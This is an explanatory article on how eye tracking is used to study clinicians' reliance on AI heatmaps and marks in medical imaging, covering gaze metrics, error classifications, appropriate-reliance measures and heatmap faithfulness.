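# How clinicians look at heatmaps and other visual explanations from medical AI

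## What clinicians are shown and how their gaze is recorded

AI systems that analyse medical images often mark the image as well as giving a result. They may add a colour layer over a chest X-ray, a box around a suspected nodule, or an outline around part of a mole. These marks are meant to let clinicians check the result against the image. Researchers record where clinicians look while reading the image to find out whether they do this and how their diagnoses change.

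One such experiment used mammograms from the Dutch breast screening programme. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, had twelve radiologists read the same 150 examinations twice, first alone and then, at least seven weeks later, with a commercial AI system. One examination came from a 67-year-old woman with a cancer in her right breast. Four radiologists found it alone, and nine found it with the AI, which gave the spot a suspicion score of at least 80 out of 100. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, also describes a 50-year-old woman with an ill-defined cancer in her left breast. The AI rated her examination as only intermediate, with a top score between 40 and 59. Eight radiologists recalled her for further tests when they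 read alone, but only four did with the AI. The AI may not explain every change, since radiologists' decisions vary between sessions even without help, and one reader switched towards recall.

Cases like these raise the question of whether an AI display leads clinicians to inspect the relevant part of the image or replaces that inspection. They also raise the question of whether clinicians who look at an explanation follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Both questions involve the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, in place of one's own examination. Gommers notes that automation bias in screening can lead radiologists to miss cancers and to recall healthy women.

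### Displays that show where and displays that show why

An AI mark is a box, outline or scored region that an AI draws around a suspected finding. Radiologists have seen such marks since the early 1990s, when developers introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography. Some early studies of CAD were favourable, but in several large ones it was associated with more recalls and biopsies but no increase in cancers found. Researchers have often attributed this to the number of false marks.

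Transpara, the system in the Dutch experiment, is a present-day version. It puts circles on suspicious soft tissue and diamonds on suspicious calcium deposits, each with a score from 1 to 100, and the highest score places the whole examination in one of four risk categories. Radiologists saw the category as soon as they opened a case, but had to click a button to see the marks and their scores. A circle with a high score shows a radiologist where to look and how suspicious the system rated that area, but not whether an irregular edge, a distortion of the surrounding tissue or something else raised the score.

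Some experiments use simulated AI marks. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) placed boxes on chest X-rays themselves and told three radiologists that the boxes were AI output with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The researchers could therefore control when the supposed AI was wrong, but its errors may not resemble those of a real product.

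A saliency heatmap is a colour layer that shows which parts of an image most influenced a model's output. Software usually computes it after the model has produced that output, as with the widely used method Grad-CAM. Heatmaps count as explanations because they concern why the model produced its output, but they show the clinician only a location. A red patch over a mole doesn't show whether the model responded to the colour, the border or a hair lying across the skin.

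Dermatology has gone furthest in adding words to visual explanations. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, covers 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen of them used images as explanations, and Grad-CAM was the most common technique, appearing in seven papers. Eight offered text that used concepts familiar to dermatologists. For some of these systems, developers train the model to predict the features dermatologists use to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole, a design that *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) contrasts with after-the-fact heatmaps. The display can then outline a region and name the feature in it. Of all these displays, an outlined feature with text comes closest to a reason that a clinician could dispute, since she can look at the region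 and decide that the feature isn't there.

Other systems show example images, usually from past cases that resemble the current one and have a known diagnosis. The clinician has to work out what the cases have in common.

### How an eye tracker works

Human vision is sharp only in the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, and resolution falls off steeply around it. Krupinski (2014) explains in *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* that radiologists and pathologists who want to see detail must therefore move the image past the fovea or, more practically, move the fovea over the image. Their gaze is informative because it shows which parts of the image they could see in detail. Llewellyn-Thomas and Lansdown published the first eye-position study in medical imaging in 1963. They found that each reader had a personal search pattern and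 that these patterns covered the images unevenly.

Asking clinicians where they looked is a poor substitute for recording their eye movements. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. Their answers were no more accurate than their guesses about where someone else would have looked.

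Most eye trackers shine infrared or near-infrared light, which the reader can't see, at the eye. The light leaves a small reflection on the cornea, and a camera follows the position of that reflection relative to the centre of the pupil. The tracker uses this relative position to compute where on the screen the reader is looking (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019, *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*). To calibrate the tracker, the reader looks at a series of known points. The Dutch mammography experiment used nine points and the Japanese chest X-ray study used sixteen. The trackers in both studies took 60 samples a second.

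Software then sorts the samples into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a pause on one spot, usually for a few tenths of a second, during which the eye takes in detail. A saccade is the fast jump to the next spot. The threshold between them is a convention and varies between studies. Gommers used a speed of 30 degrees of visual angle per second, whereas *A time slice analysis of dentistry students' visual search strategies* defines saccades as movements faster than 75 degrees per second. The minimum duration of a fixation also varies, from 50 milliseconds in the dental study to about 100 in the review by Brunyé and colleagues. Fixation counts from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare.

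Most studies of radiologists use screen-mounted trackers, since radiologists sit at a fixed workstation. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* describes the device in the Dutch experiment as a small camera unit with two infrared lights, placed in front of the monitor. Such a unit tolerates some head movement, while older or more exacting set-ups hold the head still with a chin rest. Tracking glasses let the wearer walk around, which suits a ward or an operating theatre, but they record gaze within a moving video of the scene, and someone must map it back onto the clinical image. Webcam methods estimate gaze from ordinary video without infrared light. They cost almost nothing and clinicians can use them at home, but they are often wrong by several degrees, enough to confuse a small lesion with the tissue beside it. They are better suited to showing which of two large panels a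 person is looking at.

Even good eye trackers lose track of the eyes when a reader glances down at the keyboard. Matsumoto and colleagues kept a radiologist's readings of a case only if the tracker had captured more than half of the gaze samples in each of the two sessions. The 96 X-rays with a correctly boxed lesion yielded 74, 79 and 94 usable pairs of readings for the three radiologists.

### What researchers compute from gaze

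Nearly all gaze measures depend on an area of interest, a region such as a lesion or an explanation panel for which the analyst counts gaze separately. Analysts draw the border wider than the lesion because trackers are imprecise and the eye sees well slightly to the side of where it is aimed. Matsumoto and colleagues added 50 pixels around each lesion, which was 1.1 degrees of visual angle at their viewing distance of 60 cm, or a little over a centimetre on the screen. Gommers added 3 degrees. A wider border captures more of the looks at the lesion but also more looks at the areas next to it.

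Dwell time is the total time the eye spends within an area. For the mammograms, which show each breast from two angles, Gommers summed the fixations on the cancer across all views. A long dwell time can mean that the reader found an area informative or that they found it difficult. Time to first fixation is the time between the case appearing and the eye first landing in the area. It indicates how quickly a reader finds the area, or how quickly a mark draws the eye to it.

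Coverage is the share of an image that falls within a set distance of at least one fixation. Gommers drew a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees around every fixation and calculated how much of the breast the circles covered. Radiologists who read without AI covered an average of 11.1%. Matsumoto and colleagues instead divided the lungs into cells of 50 pixels and counted each cell that the gaze path crossed, with a margin. Median coverage for their three radiologists was between 47% and 68% without boxes. These figures can't be used to compare how thorough the two groups were, because a gaze path also crosses cells in mid-saccade, when the eye takes in little, and the mammography readers worked on a much larger monitor that showed four views at once.

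The choice of radius assumes a size for the useful field of view, the area around a fixation within which a reader can do the task. For faint lung nodules, one group put it at 3.5 degrees, and another found that detection had dropped by half when the nodule was 5 degrees away. Wu and Wolfe therefore distrust absolute figures for coverage but accept comparisons between two conditions, unless there is reason to think the useful field differs between them. An overlay might change the useful field, since a bright box is visible from further away than a faint mass. Higher coverage also isn't necessarily better, because experts look at less of an image than novices do, having learned which parts they can skip. In one study of lung CT, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue, but the area they searched included the locations of 75% of the nodules.

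Transitions are movements of gaze from one area to another. The analyst labels each fixation with the area it falls in and counts how often the label changes. If a dermatologist fixates on a mole twice, then on the explanation, then on the mole again, the count is two. Frequent transitions suggest that a reader is comparing the areas. When radiologists viewed new and old mammograms side by side, they made many saccades between the two, and they worked about 15% faster when they could instead flip between the images in the same place on the screen. Transitions can only be counted between separate areas, so if a heatmap lies directly on the lesion, the count can't distinguish looking at the tissue from looking at the colour.

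### Search, recognition and decision errors

A fixation shows where a clinician looked, but the clinician may not have noticed what was there. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe recount, 24 radiologists searched chest CT scans for nodules, and the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla. Twenty did not notice it, although their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average.

Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine turned this gap between looking and reporting into a classification in the late 1970s. They tracked radiologists who were searching chest films for lung nodules and divided the missed nodules by what the eyes had done:

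- In a search error, the reader never fixated within 2.8 degrees of the nodule.
- In a recognition error, the reader fixated it for less than 600 milliseconds and moved on, apparently without telling it apart from the background.
- In a decision error, the reader fixated it for longer and still did not report it, which suggests that the reader noticed something and dismissed it.

About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. So radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they failed to report.

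These proportions do not hold for every kind of image. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors made up a relatively small share of misses on lung CT, and in virtual fly-throughs of the colon most misses were recognition errors, with hardly any search errors. The time limit is the weaker part of the scheme. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of errors in searches for several targets, criticises the use of one cut-off for all lesions, because different abnormalities take different times to recognise. Gommers set the limit at one second, then tried others up to two seconds and reached similar conclusions. Observers look at many missed lesions for much longer than any of these limits. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review on lung cancer detection, gives an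 average of 3.1 seconds for nodules that observers fixated and still missed.

The classification matters for AI displays because a mark affects the three kinds of error differently. If a radiologist never looked at a cancer, a circle around it removes the cause of the miss. A mark is less certain to correct a recognition error, though it may prompt the second look that the reader did not take. In a decision error, the radiologist has already examined the spot and judged it harmless, so a mark adds only the fact that the system flagged it. To have a good reason to change her mind, she would need to know what the system found there. Without that information, she can only defer to the system or ignore it.

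The Dutch data partly fit this expectation. Across all readings of the 75 cancers, radiologists missed 165 without AI and 115 with it. The percentages Gommers reports imply that, of these misses, search errors fell from about 21 to 10, recognition errors from about 50 to 24, and decision errors from about 94 to 81. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from cancers that radiologists had only glanced at without AI. Decision errors fell by only about a seventh, compared with about half for each of the other two types, and made up seven in ten of the misses that remained with AI. The experiment was too small to establish a shift in the mix of errors, and the AI session always came second.

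## How gaze could show whether an explanation guides inspection or replaces it

A clinician could respond to an explanation in three ways. Suppose an AI classifies a mole as malignant and highlights its lower edge. The highlight guides inspection if the dermatologist looks at that edge and decides for herself whether it is irregular. It replaces inspection if she takes the highlight as proof that the AI has found something and accepts the result without examining the skin. She may also ignore the highlight and act as she would have with the result alone.

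Diagnostic scores don't easily separate guidance from replacement, because a dermatologist who accepts whatever the AI highlights will also score well if the AI is usually right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises this problem about experiments in which explanations improved performance. The explanations may have improved people's decision-making or persuaded them to trust the AI blindly. Gaze could help tell these apart because each of the three effects should produce a different pattern. The table compares each with what the same clinician would do if she saw the AI's result without an explanation, since the result alone can also change people's gaze.

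| Effect of the explanation | Dwell time on the lesion | Coverage of the rest of the image | Errors when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guides inspection | Longer, especially on lesions she would have passed over | About the same | Fewer |
| Replaces inspection | Shorter | Lower | More |
| Has no effect, because she ignores it | The same | The same | The same |

The gaze predictions have exceptions. A clinician who is guided well by an explanation may look only briefly because she knows which feature to judge, and she may stop searching once she has found an obvious cancer. Errors are therefore better evidence of whether an explanation guided inspection or replaced it, and gaze helps explain how the errors happened. Ignoring an explanation also doesn't protect against automation bias, since a clinician can follow the words "malignant, 92%" without looking at any heatmap.

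### When the explanation covers the evidence

When a heatmap is overlaid on an image, dwell time is as ambiguous as a count of transitions, because each fixation lands on both the heatmap and the tissue under it. An eye tracker would record the same four seconds whether a dermatologist was studying the border of a mole through a red patch or working out how red the patch was.

When two things appear in the same place, people can attend to one and miss the other. In *Selective looking*, Neisser and Becklen (1975) superimposed two videos and asked viewers to press keys when significant events happened in one of them. Viewers did this without difficulty but rarely noticed odd events in the other video, and they found it very hard to monitor both at once. This may be less of a problem with heatmaps, because a heatmap refers to the tissue beneath it while the two videos showed unrelated scenes,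 but gaze position still doesn't establish whether a clinician attended to the heatmap or the tissue. Bright colour may also attract the eye whatever it means, so an early fixation on a heatmap is weak evidence that the clinician learned anything from it.

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by placing the heatmap beside a clean copy of the image, then measuring dwell time on each and counting the transitions between them. If a clinician looks at the heatmap and then spends time on the same spot in the clean image, the heatmap has probably guided her inspection. If she decides straight after looking at the heatmap, it may have replaced inspection. But software usually draws the heatmap over a second copy of the image, and if she inspects the lesion there, the ambiguity returns. Side-by-side panels also require her to find the same location in both images, so the findings may not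 hold for products that use overlays.

An on/off switch keeps the overlay in its usual place. If the software logs each use of the switch, researchers can tell which fixations fell on the image alone. The most useful fixations come just after the clinician turns the overlay off and land on the spot it had highlighted, because she is probably checking that spot. But clinicians who use the switch may be more careful than those who don't. Experimenters can deal with this by turning the overlay on and off themselves at random times.

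Experimenters can also separate the explanation from the evidence by showing a misplaced map, which highlights healthy tissue while the lesion lies elsewhere. A clinician who inspects the highlighted tissue should find nothing wrong with it and may keep searching, while one who treats the map as proof has no reason to. The AI's result can still be correct when its map is wrong, and *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) considers such cases. To learn whether clinicians respond to the map or the result, experimenters must therefore vary the correctness of each independently. Otherwise, a clinician who inspects the image and overrules a correct diagnosis because its map looks absurd would seem not to have inspected the image.

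In another design, the AI leaves a real lesion unmarked. With no colour or box on it, any fixation there is a look at the tissue. If clinicians cover less of the image than they do without AI, and miss more of these lesions, the display has replaced part of their search. The chest X-ray experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues includes such cases. They set the boxes' sensitivity and specificity at 80%, so 24 of the 120 X-rays with a nodule or mass have no box, and 12 of the 60 without one have a false box. The unboxed lesions test whether a radiologist still searches, while the false boxes test whether she judges a spot for herself once a box has drawn her to it. She might judge the boxed spots for herself but search less elsewhere, so an overlay could guide inspection of the marked spot and replace the search of the rest of the image.

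The problem is smaller in fields where the explanation and the evidence are separate texts. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, separately measured people's use of the AI's explanation and their use of the underlying evidence.

### When it makes sense to look less

Clinicians who look less at an image when they have an explanation may be neglecting the image or reading it efficiently. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman warn against relying on eye tracking alone to evaluate how well airline pilots monitor their instruments. They suggest that skilled pilots may extract information more efficiently from each fixation, leaving more attention for other mental work. Similarly, a radiologist might need only a glance to dismiss a false mark because she has seen hundreds like it.

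Checking a reliable aid less often can also be rational. A check takes time that the clinician could spend on another patient, and it helps only if the AI is wrong and the check reveals the error. It is worth making when

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the check.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI misses a cancer in one of every 1,000 examinations it rates as normal, and that an extra 30-second search of each would find half of the missed cancers. Radiologists would then spend almost 17 hours on extra searches for each additional cancer they found. If the AI missed a cancer in one of every 50 such examinations, they would spend 50 minutes, which few people would object to. Whether 17 hours is too much depends on how much harm a missed cancer does and on what else the radiologists could find in that time.

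Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, consider the extreme case in which an AI's errors are random, so nobody can detect them. A person who cares only about performance should then always follow the AI if it performs better on average than they do, and never follow it if it performs worse. Examining individual cases is useful only if some errors are systematic and people can learn to recognise them.

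This argument has weaknesses when applied to clinicians. They rarely know how often the AI is wrong on the kind of case in front of them. An AI that is excellent on average may do badly on dense breasts or dark skin, and a clinician who checks less because of the average would check less on those cases too. A long run of correct results can also lead people to check less than they should, which automation researchers call complacency. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A radiologist with a long list of scans and a ringing telephone is in a similar position. People who make high-stakes decisions also have an ethical duty of oversight, which saving time may not override.

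The meaning of a fall in dwell time or coverage depends on the AI's accuracy on that type of case, the chance that looking would reveal an error, and the harm a miss would cause. It also depends on the setting. Half of the examinations in the Dutch mammography experiment showed a cancer, far more than in real screening, so its readers had more reason to search than they would at work. A radiologist who searches less in the clinic than in the laboratory may be responding sensibly to the lower rate of cancer.

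### Measuring appropriate reliance

In any one case the clinician either follows or overrules an AI that is either right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers need all four counts because a single accuracy score can hide what changed. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) criticises the common practice of treating reliance and decision quality as the same thing. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a new display makes a clinician ten percentage points more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. She gains eight correct decisions and loses two, so her accuracy rises by six points even though she is no better at telling good advice from bad.

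The table has a weakness of its own. If a dermatologist calls a mole malignant and the AI agrees, she has "followed" the AI without relying on it at all. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide alone, then show them the advice and let them revise. With two possible answers, the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four in which the person and the AI agreed at the start, because nobody can tell from those whose judgement the person relied on. The other four give two measures:

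Relative AI reliance is the share of cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right in which the person switched to the AI's answer.

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person did not switch their answer, out of all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. Someone who always deferred to the AI would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Schemmer and colleagues regard a score of 1 on both as a theoretical ideal. As a practical standard, they count reliance as appropriate when the person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

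These measures have spread quickly, but mostly outside medicine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten measured relative AI reliance, and 20 asked participants for a decision before showing them the AI's advice. The participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 experiments.

The two-step procedure also causes a problem for eye tracking, because the clinician has already inspected the image by the time the advice appears. Her later gaze can't show whether the explanation would have replaced that inspection. Researchers can instead collect the unaided decision in a separate session, as in the Dutch experiment, if they allow for variation between sessions.

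*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that reliance should not be judged only by how each case turned out. A clinician who follows a very accurate AI on a case she cannot resolve has acted reasonably even if the AI proves wrong. The paper defines reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when the person and the AI disagree, and compares it with the level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It divides the person's shortfall from the ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. Both are losses in payoff, so researchers can count a missed cancer more heavily than an unnecessary biopsy, whereas the measures of Schemmer and colleagues give every case the same weight.

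### Two readers with the same dwell time

An invented example shows why average gaze reveals little about reliance. Two dermatologists, Anna and Ben, classify 100 photographs of moles as benign or malignant, first alone and then, weeks later, with an AI that is right in 80 cases. Alone, each dermatologist is right in 70. Each one's initial answers match the AI's in 60 cases, of which 55 are right and five wrong, and neither dermatologist changes those answers. In the other 40 cases, which are disputed, the AI is right in 25 and the dermatologist in 15.

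In the second session, each dermatologist follows the AI in 24 of their disputed cases. With the overlay off, each looks at 50 moles for two seconds and the other 50 for six seconds, a mean of four seconds per mole. A study that reported only mean dwell time and agreement with the AI would find no difference between them.

Anna, however, ends with 88 correct answers and Ben with 76. She switches to the AI's answer in 21 of the 25 cases where it is right, a relative AI reliance of 0.84, and keeps her own in 12 of the 15 where it is wrong, a relative self-reliance of 0.80. Ben switches in 15 of the 25 and keeps his own in 6 of the 15, which gives him 0.60 and 0.40. Anna does better than the AI alone. Ben improves on his unaided score but would have done better by accepting every AI answer.

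Guo and colleagues' method shows where Anna and Ben differ. If every correct answer is worth the same and a perfect reader could settle every dispute, the best possible score is 95, 15 more than the AI achieves alone. A perfect reader who followed the AI in exactly 24 disputes would score 94. Anna and Ben therefore have the same reliance loss, one point out of 15, but Anna's discrimination loss is six points and Ben's is 18.

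To find out whether looking was related to this, an analyst has to match each look with the decision that followed it. The next table shows these matches for the disputed cases.

| Disputed cases | Anna follows the AI | Ben follows the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, long look | 17 of 18 | 6 of 10 |
| AI right, brief look | 4 of 7 | 9 of 15 |
| AI wrong, long look | 1 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| AI wrong, brief look | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |

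After a long look, Anna nearly always follows the AI when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. After a brief look, she follows it in six cases out of ten, whether it is right or wrong. Ben follows it in six cases out of ten however long he looks. Of Anna's 50 long looks, 30 are at disputed cases, compared with 20 of Ben's.

With many readers, a researcher would put the same comparison into a mixed-effects logistic regression, a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome while allowing for differences between readers and between cases:

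log-odds of following the AI = a + b × (AI right) + c × (dwell time) + d × (AI right × dwell time) + reader + case.

"AI right" is 1 when the advice is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Dwell time is the time a reader spends on the lesion compared with their own average, so that slow readers don't distort the result. The coefficient c describes how longer looking relates to following the AI when it is wrong, and c + d describes this relationship when it is right. If looking helps clinicians tell correct advice from wrong advice, c should be negative and c + d positive, as they would be for Anna. If both are positive, clinicians follow the AI more when they look longer, whether or not it is right, as one would expect if they were studying a persuasive heatmap.

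Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used a similar statistical model, with separate terms for each participant and each car but no gaze data, in an experiment on used-car prices. They tested whether features of an AI display changed how often people followed correct and incorrect advice. The AI assessed each car once from photographs and once from its specifications. They chose the cars so that the AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time both when the two assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Any extra trust people placed in the advice because the assessments agreed was therefore unwarranted. Medical researchers could likewise choose cases so that the AI's advice is right equally often with neat and diffuse heatmaps.

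Even a clear result from such a model wouldn't show whether Anna overruled the AI because she looked longer, or looked longer because she already doubted it. Researchers can randomise whether a clinician sees an explanation, but they can't directly randomise how closely she attends to the tissue. They also need many AI errors to estimate the model, and in the example Anna looked briefly at only three disputed cases in which the AI was wrong.

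## Comparisons of AI heatmaps with where experts look unaided

Some researchers record clinicians' gaze without any AI and later compare it with the heatmap a model produces for the same image. These studies can show whether the heatmap would direct a clinician somewhere new, but not whether it would guide or replace her inspection, because the clinicians never see it. A heatmap that perfectly matched an expert's gaze would highlight only places she would have looked at anyway, while one that differed might draw her to a spot she had neglected or waste her time on an irrelevant one.

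### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of filters that each respond to a visual pattern. A filter's responses across the image form a feature map, a coarse grid with high values where the filter found its pattern. Grad-CAM normally uses the feature maps of the last such layer. To explain the model's score for one diagnosis, such as pneumonia, the software takes three steps:

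1. It calculates how much the score would change if each value in each feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
2. It averages the gradients over each feature map, which gives the map a single weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖᵢ.
3. It multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero: Hᵢ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖᵢ).

Here y is the score, Aₖᵢ is the value of feature map k in cell i, Z is the number of cells and Hᵢ is the heat in cell i. Suppose a network has only two feature maps, with weights of 2 and −1. In a cell where their values are 0.8 and 0.3, the total is 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3, so the cell is highlighted. In a cell where they are 0.1 and 0.6, the total is −0.4, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. A Grad-CAM heatmap therefore leaves out whatever counted against the diagnosis.

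The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it, so the smooth patch of colour on the screen looks more precise than it is. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, applied Grad-CAM to brain scans 384 pixels wide. The last layer of their network, a ResNet-50, reduces each scan to a grid of 12 by 12 cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide.

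### Measuring how well two maps match

To compare gaze with a heatmap, researchers first turn the fixations into a map. They place a blurred spot at each fixation, usually stronger for longer fixations, and add the spots together.

One common measure of the difference between two maps is Kullback-Leibler divergence. The researcher scales each map so that its values add up to 1, then calculates

D = Σ p × ln(p/q),

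where p is the share of gaze in a cell and q is the share of heat. Here is the calculation for an invented image with four cells:

| Cell | Gaze (p) | Heatmap (q) | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.458 |
| Top right | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.122 |
| Bottom left | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.139 |

The total is 0.37. Identical maps would score 0. Swapping the two maps gives 0.43, so some researchers average the two totals, which gives 0.40 here.

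The divergence is infinite if the heatmap has no heat in a cell where the expert looked, so software replaces the zero with a tiny number. Suppose the heatmap's shares were 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The divergence would be 6.3 if the software replaced the zero with a millionth, and 9.8 if it used a billionth. Large scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Intersection over union is a simpler measure. The researcher keeps only the strongest part of each map and divides the area the two parts share by the total area they cover together. The result runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical areas.

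Both measures can reward a heatmap for matching a habit. People tend to look at the centre of any picture, and radiologists reading chest X-rays look mostly at the lungs, which appear in nearly the same place on every film. A heatmap that always lit up the lungs would score well without any information about the patient. Shuffled scores correct for this by also comparing the heatmap with the average gaze over many images:

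shuffled correlation = correlation with gaze on this image − correlation with average gaze.

A positive score means that the heatmap picks out what was unusual about the way experts looked at this particular image.

### Radiologists, geneticists and pathologists

The correction made a large difference in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021). The study used 91 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read while dictating a report. The researchers measured agreement among the radiologists by comparing each one's gaze map with the average of the other four. They then compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with the same averages, and did the same with a plain outline of the lung area as a deliberately crude baseline.

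The outline, which contains no information about disease, had an ordinary correlation of 0.64 with the radiologists' gaze, about the same as another radiologist's gaze (0.63) and higher than the best Grad-CAM heatmaps (0.44). On the shuffled score, the outline scored only −0.19, because it resembled the average gaze much more than the gaze on any particular film. The best Grad-CAM heatmaps scored 0.029 on that measure and another radiologist's gaze scored 0.028.

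Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues concluded that, after controlling for where radiologists habitually look, heatmaps could be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as other radiologists' gaze was. But this was a low standard, because on a scale from −2 to 2, the radiologists themselves barely agreed beyond their shared habits. On another shuffled measure, Grad-CAM did less well than a colleague's gaze map. Its heatmap was hotter at a point where radiologists looked on a given film than at a point drawn from their average gaze about 53% of the time, compared with 56% for a colleague's gaze map and 50% for chance. The similarity came from the abnormal films, and on the 17 normal ones the heatmaps did no better than chance.

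Clinical geneticists, who recognise some inherited conditions partly from a patient's face, differed more clearly from a model in where they looked. Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, showed 16 photographs for seven seconds each to 22 clinicians and 22 non-clinicians. Ten of the photographs showed people with different genetic conditions. The researchers made the model's maps by occlusion instead of Grad-CAM, blanking out a small square of the photograph, recording how far the probability of the correct diagnosis fell, and repeating this across the face. They also subtracted each group's average gaze, because everyone looks at the eyes, nose and mouth.

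For clinicians who recognised that the person had a condition, the intersection over union with the model's map averaged 0.15, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence was 11.15. An overlap of 0.15 means that about a quarter of each map lay inside the other. This is still more than chance, as two randomly placed areas of roughly the same size as those here, each covering 7% of a face, would score about 0.04. The same clinicians were much closer to successful non-clinicians, with an intersection over union of 0.47 and a divergence of 2.73.

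Some of the difference may arise because the model and the clinicians had different tasks. The model's map concerned a specific diagnosis, but a clinician counted as successful if she saw that something was wrong. All 21 clinicians with usable data for the photograph of Noonan syndrome did so, but only nine named the syndrome. Duong and colleagues add that an expert may see the decisive feature immediately and spend the remaining seconds looking for subtler ones. Her gaze map would then be strongest in places that mattered less to her diagnosis.

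In a study of basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin tumour, the regions of a slide that a network's map weighted most heavily also differed significantly from those that pathologists looked at. Kimeswenger, Tschandl and colleagues trained the network on 820 microscope slides (*Artificial neural networks and pathologists recognize basal cell carcinomas*, 2021). It found 96.5% of the tumours and correctly classified 91% of the tumour-free tissue. They suggest that networks might reveal patterns that pathologists have not used for diagnosis. The network's accuracy makes this plausible, but a network can also be accurate because it has learned a shortcut, such as a feature of how a laboratory prepared its slides. Comparing the network's map with pathologists' gaze can't show whether it has learned a new diagnostic pattern or a shortcut.

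### Whether the model used what the heatmap highlights

Some studies compare heatmaps with outlines that radiologists have drawn around each finding, instead of with their gaze. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) tested seven ways of making heatmaps on ten conditions. All seven located the findings less accurately than radiologists did. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but it fell furthest behind radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported the result as a warning against relying on heatmaps in the clinic.

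These studies, from 2021 to 2024, asked whether heatmaps fall in the right place. In 2026, researchers have put more effort into testing whether heatmaps are faithful, meaning that the highlighted areas affected the model's output. A heatmap can fall in the right place, and even match an expert's gaze, without being faithful. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Adebayo and colleagues had already shown that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. If a heatmap would look much the same for an untrained model, it can't explain what the trained model has learned.

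Akter and colleagues measured the location and faithfulness of heatmaps separately on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. They compared an ordinary network with one trained to produce consistent heatmaps when an image was flipped or cropped. The hottest point fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans with this training, compared with 27% for the ordinary network, and the share of heat inside the tumour was 18% compared with 11%.

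To test faithfulness, they first blanked out pixels from hottest to coolest. If the hottest pixels mattered, the model's confidence should fall quickly. The new heatmaps did slightly worse on this test, slightly better when the researchers started with a blank image and restored the hottest pixels first, and no differently when whole regions were removed. The heatmaps had become more convincing to anyone who knew where the tumour was, but there was no consistent sign that they described the model better. These tests also have a weakness, because a half-blanked scan is unlike the model's training images, and the model's response may partly reflect that.

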